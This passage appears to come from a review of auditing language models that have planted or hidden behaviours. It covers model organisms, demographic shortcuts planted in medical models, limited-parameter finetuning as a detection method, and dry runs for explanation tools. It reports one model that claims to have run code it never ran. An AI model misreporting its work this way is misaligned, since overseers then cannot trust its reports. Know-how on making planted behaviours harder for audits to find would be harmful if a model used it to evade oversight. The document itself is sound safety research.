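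Four interpretability tools revealed a planted behaviour much more easily with some training methods than with others. Models were often harder to interpret when the researchers had built the behaviour into a normal stage of training instead of adding it afterwards. No training method consistently produced the easiest models to interpret across behaviours and tools. A tool's score on one model with a planted behaviour therefore depends partly on how that model was trained.

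### Damage that makes them hard to find

Planting a behaviour can also make an auditing method look worse than it is. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) describe models trained to use a hidden rule to decide whether to buy a car. The training taught them to answer only "yes" or "no", and one gave no reason when asked to explain its decision. Asking that model for its reasons fails, but this is weak evidence about how well asking would work on a model that can still hold a conversation.

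Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models on the same rules with a gentler method. The originals had kept 85.7% of the base model's score for chat quality, and the retrained models recovered much of the loss. The nine tools they then tested included the logit lens, which translates intermediate activations into words. It improved most at recovering the rule in the models whose general abilities had improved most. Among 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, the logit lens also worked better in those that had kept more general knowledge. That sample covers three behaviours, so differences between the behaviours may account for part of the correlation.

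They also planted three demographic shortcuts in models that answer medical questions: favouring rheumatoid arthritis as the diagnosis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients and low doses for Asian patients. These are closer to natural shortcuts than a fixation on submarines, because a medical model could plausibly learn them from its training data. The researchers measured how often each model chose the biased answer with and without the patient's sex, age or race in the case description. This comparison distinguishes a model that uses the shortcut from one that gives the biased answer every time.

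Advice on how to build models with planted behaviour conflicts. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible, while Wang and colleagues warn against mixing in chat data indiscriminately, because in some cases it made the models' answers worse. The kind of data may partly explain the disagreement, since Minder and colleagues used web text in their experiment. Wang and colleagues instead average the trained model's weights with those of the original. This restores general abilities but can also weaken the planted behaviour, so researchers have to check both.

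### From planted to natural behaviours

The most direct way to test whether a result carries over is to try the same method on both planted and natural behaviours. Kane, Jiao and colleagues did this in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026). Their method trains a model briefly on examples of a suspected behaviour while changing only a small, random share of its trainable weights. They expected a model that already had the behaviour to pick it up more readily than one that did not.

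The new method was first tried on five models with planted behaviours, each paired with a control model. It told all five pairs apart, which ten prompting techniques had failed to do. It also distinguished seven *AuditBench* models from their original version.

The researchers then tested the method on behaviours that nobody had planted. Google's Gemma 3 27B sometimes expresses apparent distress in long conversations, and the method separated it from two models that don't. Another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, sometimes claims to have run code that it never ran. Training on 5% of the weights produced this behaviour at 64% of the level reached with full training. The figure was 0% for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier search had not found in this model.

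At least one method has worked on both planted and natural behaviours. The evidence is limited to two natural behaviours, both already documented, and Kane and colleagues did not establish how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm. The method also requires examples of the suspected behaviour, so it can confirm a suspicion but can't discover a behaviour nobody suspected.

The best setting also varied between comparisons. For most of the first planted behaviours, the models and their controls differed most when 3% to 10% of the weights could change. The difference was clearest at 10% to 20% for the *AuditBench* models, and at 15% to 25% when Gemma was compared with other models. An auditor who had chosen the setting using only the first group might have missed Gemma's behaviour.

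### A dry run before the real model

Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers first train other models that are guaranteed to use certain known features, and check that the planned explanation method highlights those features before using it to analyse their actual model.

For the X-ray network, a developer could train a new network of the same type on the same images, with a small tag added to some of them, and verify that the new network relies on the tag. The developer should also run the explanation method on a network trained without the decoy, since a method that highlights every tag would otherwise pass. Repeating the test with different decoys, from an obvious tag to a faint blur, would show which kinds of shortcut the method can find. The developer should then keep the method's settings, such as the baseline for integrated gradients, the same for the real network.

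If the method fails, the developer should fix or replace it before relying on it. If it passes, the developer has reason to investigate what it flags in the real network, for instance by removing a flagged tag from the images.

Passing the dry run gives much weaker support to a report of no shortcut. Suppose one network in five relies on a tag. In the dry run, the method detects the tag in 90% of the networks that use it and raises a false alarm for 10% of the others. If it finds no tag in the real network, the chance that the network relies on one falls from 20% to about 3%. But if natural tags are fainter and the method detects only 30% of them, the chance falls only to about 16%. The developer can't tell from the dry run which figure applies unless the planted tags were as faint as the natural ones.
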